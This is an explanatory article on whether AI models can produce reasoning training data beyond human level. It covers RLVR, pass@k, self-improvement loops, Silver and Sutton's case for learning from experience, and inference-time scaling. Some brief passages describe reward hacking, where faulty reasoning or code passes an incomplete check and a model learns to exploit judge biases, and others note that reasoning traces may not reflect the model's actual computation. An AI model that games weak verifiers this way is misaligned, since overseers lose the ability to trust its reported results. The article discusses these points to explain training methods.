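# Self-improving reasoning and superintelligence: whether AI models can produce training data beyond human level

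## Reasoning models, and what "beyond human level" can mean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes much of the recent progress on hard tasks in mathematics, coding and science to reasoning models.

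A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers argue that AI cannot reach this level by learning mainly from human writing, and that models must therefore improve their own reasoning and produce their own reasoning data. "Beyond human level" can mean at least four things when applied to such data, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some background on how developers build these models.

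### From human text to a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather text, much of it from the web, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units act on one another, to make the right tokens a little more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six open models, the largest of which has about 375 billion weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses most of the computation and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The result is a base model, which developers then refine by further training, known as post-training.

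The share of the text that humans wrote varies. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books. The company added no synthetic data (data produced by a model or program), but some of the pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. The text also included a great deal of mathematics and code. According to the paper, this is why the base model could already produce plausible solutions before anyone trained it to reason.

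A reasoning trace is the series of steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its use with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without a trace answered "a sugar cube" and then explained each line to fit. A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle because neither has much to do with height or drowning, and settled on a coffee bean.

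The model produces the trace by next-token prediction, as it does any other text. Writing a trace can help because the model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so a long problem becomes a series of shorter ones. However, the trace is not a transcript of the computation inside the model. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) question whether traces reflect that computation or merely justify an answer the model has already reached.

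Reinforcement learning is one way to get better traces from a base model. The model attempts a problem, a verifier assigns the attempt a reward, and training updates the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The verifier judges an answer or a step, and can be a proof checker, a test suite, a reference answer or another model. When the check is automatic, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

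*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of an automatic check. A model had to write a function that determines whether any two numbers in a list lie within a given distance of each other. Its code compared only adjacent numbers. It passed three tests and failed the fourth, on the list 1, 5, 1.2, where the two close numbers are not adjacent. The faulty code would have counted as correct if the test suite had included only the first three tests.

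Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero with this method alone, starting from the base model. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a fixed rule rewarded a correct final answer and the prescribed layout, but not the quality of the reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and the model more often rechecked a step or tried another route, although nobody had supplied examples of this behavior at this stage.

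In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train the model to reproduce expert traces token by token. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this kind of imitation targets one particular expert trace, whereas RLVR reinforces any trace that ends in the right answer. RLVR can therefore lead to ways of reasoning that nobody demonstrated, but it can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

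Both methods are used at training time, when the model's weights change. At inference time, when people use the trained model, the weights stay fixed. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to classify reasoning methods. Some methods spend more computation on each answer, for instance by sampling several traces and picking the best, while others train the model to reason better from the start. Extra computation at inference time doesn't change the model, so the model has to repeat the work the next time the question comes up. But developers can keep the good traces and train on them later.

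### Pass@k: success over many attempts

Much of this work depends on sampling many attempts and finding a good one among them, so researchers need a measure of how often a good one is there. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

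pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the set. The order of operations matters, because problems differ so much in difficulty. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex and printed three sample problems on which one attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula then gives:

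| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Middling | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Because of the hard problem, the true figure at k = 100 is lower than the nearly 100% that the formula gives for the average success rate of 36%. The pattern is similar on the full set of 164 problems, where Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

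In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample sets that contain no correct sample. Substituting c/n for p is simpler but gives a biased estimate.

A high pass@k means only that at least one of the k samples is likely to be correct. A version of Codex trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems on its first attempt. It solved 77.5% when it wrote 100 samples per problem and unit tests were used to select a correct one. It solved 44.5% when the sample it rated most probable was chosen without using the tests. So about 33 of the 40 percentage points that 100 attempts could add depended on having a reliable check.

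### Four senses of "beyond human level"

Reasoning data might be beyond human level in any of these senses:

- (a) it is more plentiful or cheaper than what people could write;
- (b) it trains a better model than human-written data does;
- (c) it contains reasoning that no person had produced, but that people can check;
- (d) it contains reasoning that people can neither produce nor check unaided.

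Later sections state which sense a result bears on.

Sense (a) is already routine. Ke and colleagues call the cost of step-by-step solutions from human annotators prohibitive. *K2-Horizon* instead generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, including traces for 250 million mathematics problems. It left most of this text unchecked, without comparing the mathematical solutions with reference answers or running the generated code. The paper argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, and that a strict filter would discard those and make the data less varied. No single trace in such a corpus has to be better than what a competent person would write.

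For sense (b), *It's All Training* (2026) reports a fairly clean comparison of three models of about 600 million weights that differed only in their pretraining data. One learned from SYNTH, a corpus that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, another from English Wikipedia itself, and the third from educational PDF documents. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in the answer format. Some of that lead presumably comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, because a much stronger model supplied the examples used to train SYNTH's generators. SYNTH's reasoning traces account for little of the lead. Removing them hardly changed the multiple-choice score and lowered the open-ended score from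 24.3% to 22.0%.

Other experiments isolate the effect of the traces, and in these too human writing worked poorly as training data. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a model with 9 billion weights learned more from a larger model's traces than from correct human-written ones, even when the larger model's traces ended in wrong answers. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, a smaller student's accuracy rose from 17% to as much as 20%. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) found that training directly on human solutions worked much worse than having the model write its own reasoning with part of a human solution as a guide.

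One explanation is that people rarely write down how they solved something. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) points out that people usually write up a solution after they have found it, often putting the conclusion before the steps that support it, and that their styles vary widely. Guo and colleagues add that human answers tend to omit reflection and checking. If this explanation is right, human text is worse training material here because of how it is written. These results are then weak evidence about whose reasoning is better, since a trace can teach well even when it is wrong.

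Sense (c) concerns the content. Bengio and colleagues mention AI systems that have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. Nobody had written those algorithms down before, but a programmer can check one by running it, comparing its output with the old method's and counting the operations. A high exam score does not qualify, because the people who set the exam knew how to solve every problem in it. This applies to R1-Zero's score of 86.7% on the AIME, which was far above the average human competitor's and was reached by giving the most common answer from several attempts.

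An example of sense (d) would be a machine-written proof that is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime but that a proof-checking program accepts line by line. People could not check the proof unaided, but the program still gives them grounds for trusting the result and provides a reward for training. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to carry models past human ability wherever a verifier can check the outcome, however hard the task is for people. They do not expect the same for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to construct. People have to judge the output of those tasks, and Yang and Xerri (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, warn that human feedback may no longer be informative enough once models approach human level in a field.

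A trace can also be hard for a human to follow because it leaves things out, which is not a sign of superior reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether an outside checker could reach the model's answer from the written steps, and finds that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure this.

### The loop in outline

The proposal for getting past human data combines these components in a loop. A person or a model poses a problem, the current model attempts it many times, a verifier checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

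*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a small version. In each round, the model writes eight solutions to every training problem and trains on those that pass an acceptance rule. By the pass@k formula, a problem that the model solves 17% of the time produces at least one correct solution in about 77% of rounds, and a problem that it solves 0.5% of the time does so in about 4%. A problem that it never solves contributes nothing until training on other problems enables the model to solve it.

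The acceptance rule determines which solutions the next model trains on. One solution in that work reaches the correct answer, 45, through a step that gives 9 × 5 as 50. If the rule checks only the final answer, the next model trains on this faulty step, whereas recomputing every step would exclude the solution. Under either rule, the problems and their correct answers come from outside the loop, so a model would also need a source for those to keep improving without people.

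## Why superintelligence is said to require self-improving reasoning

Developers could do without such a loop and go on training models on what people write. The best-known case against relying on that comes from Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay of April 2025. David Silver led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Their argument comes to five steps:

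1. A model that learns by imitating people ends up near human level.
2. Useful human data is finite, and developers have used most of it or soon will.
3. A stronger model outgrows any fixed recipe for synthetic data.
4. Human graders cannot reward an idea that they do not recognize as good.
5. So a system that is to go far beyond people must generate its own experience and judge it by the results.

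"Experience" here means data that a system produces by acting on something, such as a proof checker, a computer or a laboratory, and observing what happens. The essay reports no experiments of its own, so most of the evidence on each step must come from other work.

### Imitation and the human level

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation reproduces many human abilities competently, but they doubt that it can go much further, because no dataset contains a theorem that nobody has proved. A model also inherits the mistakes of the people it imitates. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world.

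The obvious reply is that a language model imitates many people, not just one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean that a model outperforms every expert who supplied its training data. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6% of questions and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

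| Experts who are right | Share of questions | Success when copying an expert at random | Success when taking the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 60% | 64.8% |

A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts gave it, which amounts to copying an expert at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the experts contribute equally to the data, the imitator's expected reward is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. To beat the best expert, the model has to give the most common answer instead. Developers can make it do this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable outputs.

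With 101 such experts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Combining answers can help a lot even when each expert knows little. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts about an invented world. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were spread over many different wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common.

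Real experts share many of their mistakes, and this limits the gain. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to predict the next move in records of human chess games. The first model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, better than anyone they had learned from. The third did not get past 1500.

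The paper's explanation is that weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while stronger players choose more similar moves, which leaves less random error to remove. The variety of moves in common positions did fall as the rating limit rose. But the experiment had only three models and never changed the variety while holding skill constant, so the explanation is plausible but not established. In any case, this kind of vote can only return a move that many of the players already favor. The models' rating of 1500 was more than 600 points below that of the chess engine Stockfish at level 5, whereas AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself, beat the best engines of its day. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

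Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model could outperform the people it learns from. In one, the model learns whose answers to trust on each topic, provided that people write more about what they know than about what they get wrong. It could then match the best specialist in every field. No person has that breadth, but the model would not be a superintelligence, because it would not beat any specialist at their own subject.

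A model can also combine facts that no single person holds. If one writer knows which town an inventor was born in, and another knows which country the town is in, the model can name the inventor's country of birth although neither writer could. This case is harder for Silver and Sutton to answer. Many discoveries join known results from different fields, and a model that made one would produce reasoning beyond human level in sense (c), meaning reasoning that is new but can be checked. But combining known facts cannot supply an observation that nobody has made. So the first step is too strong if it means that an imitator never surpasses its teachers. It is more defensible as a claim that an imitator depends on what its teachers collectively knew.

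### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the part of the web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, but developers can use that portion several times. Adjusted for quality and reuse, the stock in 2028 is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens, or 27 times what DeepSeek used to train the base model behind R1-Zero. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If this growth continued, with some slowing as computing power became harder to add, the largest training set would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

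Some newer assessments are gloomier. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that the next generation of leading models will need about 100 times the computation and 10 times the data, and that the available text will cover only a tenth of the data needed. This seems to assume that current models already use nearly all the text worth using. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading researchers say the good human text has already run out. It also cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, so the growth of the web no longer shows that the stock of human writing is growing.

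Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Learning more from the same text is a better remedy. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on only 200 million tokens, with as much computation as the models could use. With the standard recipe, repeating the text too many times or making the model too large worsened predictions on new text, because the model fitted its training text too closely. Penalizing large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual helped, as did averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the improved one.

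If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a saving of that size postpones the shortage by a little under two years. This assumes the saving carries over to training sets tens of thousands of times larger, as Kim and colleagues predict from the trend in their results. They also estimate that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, levels off with each method, though at a lower value with better methods. It approaches 3.43 as a single model grows without limit, and 3.27 as the number of averaged models does.

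Even so, a shortage of text does not by itself hold AI at human level. A hundred times as much human writing would still not contain the theorems that nobody had proved. The shortage mainly affects how soon developers need another source of data. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably get around the shortage with synthetic data, data from other fields and more efficient training. They also think models will probably have to learn from interacting with the real world to surpass what people know about it, which is closer to Silver and Sutton's view.

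### Fixed recipes for synthetic data

Silver and Sutton assert that a stronger model will quickly outgrow "any static procedure" for generating data, and they offer no measurement. The mechanism is easy to see in reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, though. The method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the rule. If attempt i earns reward r_i, training weights it by

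A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

As a model improves, it learns less from each old problem. When every attempt at a problem is right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost always produce a mixture of right and wrong answers in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 98% of the time, all 16 attempts will be right about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶).

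An agent can also exhaust what it can learn from a very large set of tasks. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) discuss AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The training software favored the variants from which the agent could learn most, but new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, so the case only partly supports Silver and Sutton.

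For pretraining, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of human text. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the final model is no better than one trained on human text. Purely synthetic text has done well mostly with small models or on narrow tasks, as in the SYNTH comparison of 600-million-weight models. Sutton is more critical. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep updating its picture of the world.

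It is less clear how far a fixed recipe can take a model before the model outgrows it. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights on 40 billion tokens each, but limited each to 10 billion tokens of ordinary documents. One model was trained on the documents four times and stopped improving or improved slowly. The other was trained on them once, with generated reasoning added to the text. It was still improving steadily when training ended, most visibly in mathematics, so the experiment does not show where those gains would stop.

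"Static" here refers to a fixed set of tasks or a fixed generator, which a model outgrows. In self-play, where copies of a model act as each other's opponents, the rules of the game and the training procedure can stay the same for the whole run, but the data still gets harder because the opponent improves along with the learner. Silver and Sutton want this kind of method, which can keep pace with the current model because it uses that model to produce the data.

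### Human graders

In much of today's training, experts score a model's advice or proposed experiments before anyone has tried them. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, since the model cannot discover a strategy that its graders undervalue. They would replace it with grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from a person who tasted the cake, rather than an expert who only read the recipe.

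Hughes and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, for example, learned to play moves that professionals would rarely choose but that beat the best of them. A professional grading one move at a time would presumably have marked some of these down, but AlphaGo was rewarded for them because they led to wins.

However, people can often recognize what they could not have produced. A mathematician can follow and reward a proof she would never have found. Graders can also learn. Hughes and colleagues report that people who studied AlphaGo's play won more often against it, although AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat them. The ceiling therefore rises as people learn, though perhaps more slowly than the model improves. This limit matters most for reasoning in sense (d), which people can neither produce nor check unaided.

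Grounded rewards don't remove human judgment either, because someone has to decide what to measure. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. The choice of measures would then be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton admit that this does not guarantee a system whose goals match its users' goals. Obtaining grounded rewards can also be slow, since a new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials.

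### What follows from the premises

Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

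E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that something harder to predict is always on the way. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that a longer history makes the same product easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails the first condition once the viewer has learned what noise is like. One that keeps switching to an unrelated random pattern fails the second.

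They argue that people acquire new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superhuman system, which by definition can do a wide range of things better than anyone, must be capable of it too. In their view, training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce this ability, and the system will have to form explanations, test them against evidence and revise them.

This describes what a superintelligence would do but leaves much about its training open. A system might make one discovery after another with fixed weights, by searching for a long time and keeping notes. Silver and Sutton allow for this, since they count a model's adaptation to the text in its context as learning. "Self-improving" therefore need not mean that the model retrains itself.

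The five-step argument also has a gap. Its first four steps imply that new information must come from a source other than existing human text and opinion. New human research would qualify, but a model that relied on it would follow people rather than get far ahead of them. To get far ahead, a system seems to need to produce results that people have not, and there must be some way other than expert opinion to tell the good results from the bad. The argument does not establish that the system must also pose its own problems, build its own tests or work alone.

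Generating and judging its own experience is not enough to make a system superintelligent either. AlphaGo played against itself, with the rules of Go determining the winner, and became superhuman only at Go. Hughes and colleagues say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself make discoveries that draw on several fields. Silver and Sutton concede that such agents never moved from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

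The premises don't support the further condition of working without people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience. One of their main examples, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million.

People can thus contribute to varying degrees, which Yang and colleagues rank by who judges the model's work and who supplies its tasks.

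| Level | How the learning works | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| L0: per-instance human supervision | People supply an answer, preference or judgment for every training example | Each new task needs more human work, which is expensive in expert fields |
| L1: human-grounded evaluation | A reward model, a list of criteria or an AI judge applies human standards to many outputs | The judge has biases, and the model learns to exploit them |
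| L2: reward beyond human evaluation | Reward comes from the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, available references or events in an environment | Shared mistakes grow stronger, and incomplete tests reward the wrong behavior |
| L3: experience beyond human design | The system also generates, finds or selects tasks and environments, within goals that people set | Tasks are invalid, too easy, too hard or too much alike |
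| L4: autonomous co-evolution | Model, rewards, tasks and environments all adapt together, while people set the purpose and safety limits and provide independent oversight | The parts adapt to one another while performance on outside measures stalls or falls |

Automatic scoring alone does not move a system to a higher level. Yang and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as an example of the lowest level, L0, because although a program marks the answers, each new question still needs a reference answer or a set of tests. A proof checker, by contrast, can judge any number of new proofs with the same fixed rules. The levels do not measure ability or safety, so a system at L4 could be weaker than one at L0. Yang and colleagues describe L4 as an idealized loop, and people still have a role at that level.

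### Three research programs

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the most ambitious plan, to build AI that learns without human data. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about his plans, Silver left DeepMind to found the company and reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round, a record for a European startup. AlphaZero is the obvious precedent, and a system that never learns from people cannot inherit their mistakes. But the plan goes beyond what Silver and Sutton argue in their essay. They credit human data with the breadth that game-playing agents lacked, and they want to combine that breadth with learning from experience. They also suggest that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning.

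A more common approach is to add reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Hughes and colleagues argue that human text gives a model some sense of what people find interesting, as well as knowledge. This helps because the space of possible discoveries is enormous and most of it interests no one. However, the model may also keep human habits of thought that a model trained from scratch would have avoided. Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for reasoning.

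In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, object to the aim of removing people from the process. They want developers to build AI to do AI research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analyzing errors. They expect this to be safer because people can steer at every stage, and they quote Silver and Sutton's admission that autonomous agents leave fewer opportunities to intervene. They also expect it to be faster. Past advances paired new data with new methods, such as the labeled image collection ImageNet with the neural network AlexNet, and researchers found each pairing only after many dead ends.

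Co-improvement is also meant to address the problem of human graders by raising people's understanding along with the AI's. The claim about speed is a forecast, and it depends on people still having something to add. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and co-improvement, if it succeeds, to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself.

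## Improving answers at inference time

A system that learns from its own reasoning must first produce reasoning that is better than its usual output. A model with fixed weights can do this by using more computation on each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel scaling (many independent attempts), sequential scaling (one attempt improved in rounds) and internal scaling (the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question).

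Internal scaling is the simplest method for the user. A longer trace gives the model more room to recheck its work and change its approach, as R1-Zero learned to do. Ke and colleagues quote OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its reasoning model o1, which reported that performance kept improving as the model spent more time thinking. But a model can only write a trace of limited length, and past some point it works better to spend the same computation on several separate attempts.

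### Many attempts, one answer

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The user, however, wants one answer and not a list of 100, and the chance that this answer is right depends on how the system picks it:

| How the system picks from 100 attempts | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
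|---|---|
| At random | 2% |
| By majority vote, if one particular wrong answer comes up 10% of the time | under 1% |
| At random from those a checker accepts, if it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones | 29% |
| With a perfect checker | 87% |

A vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. Here the right answer gets about two votes and the most common wrong answer gets about ten, so more attempts would only make the wrong result more certain. The imperfect checker does much better, but it accepts about five wrong answers along with the two right ones.

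In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues measured how often models fail to select a correct answer they have already produced. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems. In 457 of the 500 cases, at least one of the three programs was correct, but when the same model read all three and chose one, it submitted a correct program in only 376. Many of these failures occurred because the model didn't return a usable choice, rather than because it judged the programs badly. Falling back on the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. Running the programs on the example tests printed with each problem raised it to 453, without using the model as a judge.

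Mathematics problems come without example tests. On these problems, selecting by the model's own judgment, with the same fallback, produced 186 correct answers from 292 sets of three. A simple vote produced 182, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 87% figure also assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. But attempts by the same model share its misconceptions. If 2% is an average over 50 problems, the model might always solve one of them and never solve the other 49. Then 100 attempts at each problem would still solve only 2% of the set.

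### Tree search

Sampling complete attempts wastes computation when an otherwise good attempt goes wrong at a single step. Tree search branches at the intermediate steps instead. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how AlphaZero does this in board games. A neural network estimates a position's value and gives a probability for each possible move. The search uses these to decide which lines of play to follow further. Each new position updates the estimates for the moves that led there, so promising lines get more computation.

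In a tree search over reasoning, a position is a partial solution and a move is a next step. The theorem prover AlphaProof searches this way, and a proof checker rejects invalid steps. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), it ran with either 1,000 or 16,000 simulations per problem, where each simulation is one pass down the tree.

Reasoning in ordinary language has no such check on single steps, so the search relies on a model, the verifier, to guess which partial solutions are promising. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work on mathematical problems in which these guesses limited the benefit of searching more, because the verifier misranked candidates and cut off valid paths, along with every solution that lay beyond them.

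### Critique and revision

A model can also criticize its answer and write a new one. In early work from 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when correcting themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, retested self-correction on five newer models and found that the result depends on the task. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on this task, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. On broader reasoning and knowledge tests, models did so on up to 13.25% of the questions, although most still improved overall.

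Yang, Li and colleagues give the arithmetic behind such results. Let p be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

so revision helps only when p is below r/(r + d). On one multiple-choice test in Stav and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 35%, corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38% of its right ones. The break-even point is 34%, and the model duly lost half a percentage point. A model that started at 20% and revised in the same way would have gained eight points. As models improve they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose, so revision has to become more selective just to break even.

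Even when revision improves on the first answer, independent attempts might be a better use of the extra computation. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the same number of solutions for each, and independent attempts did better in mathematics and programming. The vote or test that picks among independent attempts explained little of the gap, which remained when the same selection was applied to the revised solutions. The longer text that a revising model has to read also explained little, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy.

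Exploration did differ. Models that could see their earlier solutions thought for less time and often reproduced them almost unchanged. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote independently had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical, while successive revisions averaged about 0.96. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may explore more.

Feedback from outside the model can help it correct its answers. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop around the proof checker Lean. The model edits a proof, Lean returns the errors and the steps that remain to be proved, and the model tries again. When a submitted proof fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues from there. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one long attempt at each problem solved more of them than three attempts by a comparable single-agent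 system, at a lower average cost per success. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summary, and another took 95 hours.

Here the feedback shows whether the model's last version was wrong, and the error messages show where. The feedback has to be informative, though. Gu and colleagues found a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same programming test with the same error and submitted the same program three times.

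### Diminishing returns

The pass@k formula implies that the number of attempts needed rises quickly as problems get harder. For an even chance of at least one correct attempt, a model needs about 35 attempts if it succeeds 2% of the time, about 350 if it succeeds 0.2% of the time and about 3,500 at 0.02%. As a result, once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, each further one often takes exponentially more computation, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

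In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between search and training in a setting where both are easy to vary. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess, so an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games.

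Jones notes that a much simpler game gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Playing Hex well may therefore be similar to picking the best of many samples, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

The agents also searched before each move. As Jones enlarged the search from 1 position to 512, playing strength followed an S-shaped curve and leveled off. Where the curve was rising, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. Jones argues that the two are nearly interchangeable, even though a training run takes vastly more computation than a move, because search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position that might arise.

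Rougher evidence suggests that language models can trade training computation for inference computation at a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best models at different levels of training computation on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although the post gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. The comparison doesn't control for model type or release date, so the similarity to Jones's figure may be a coincidence.

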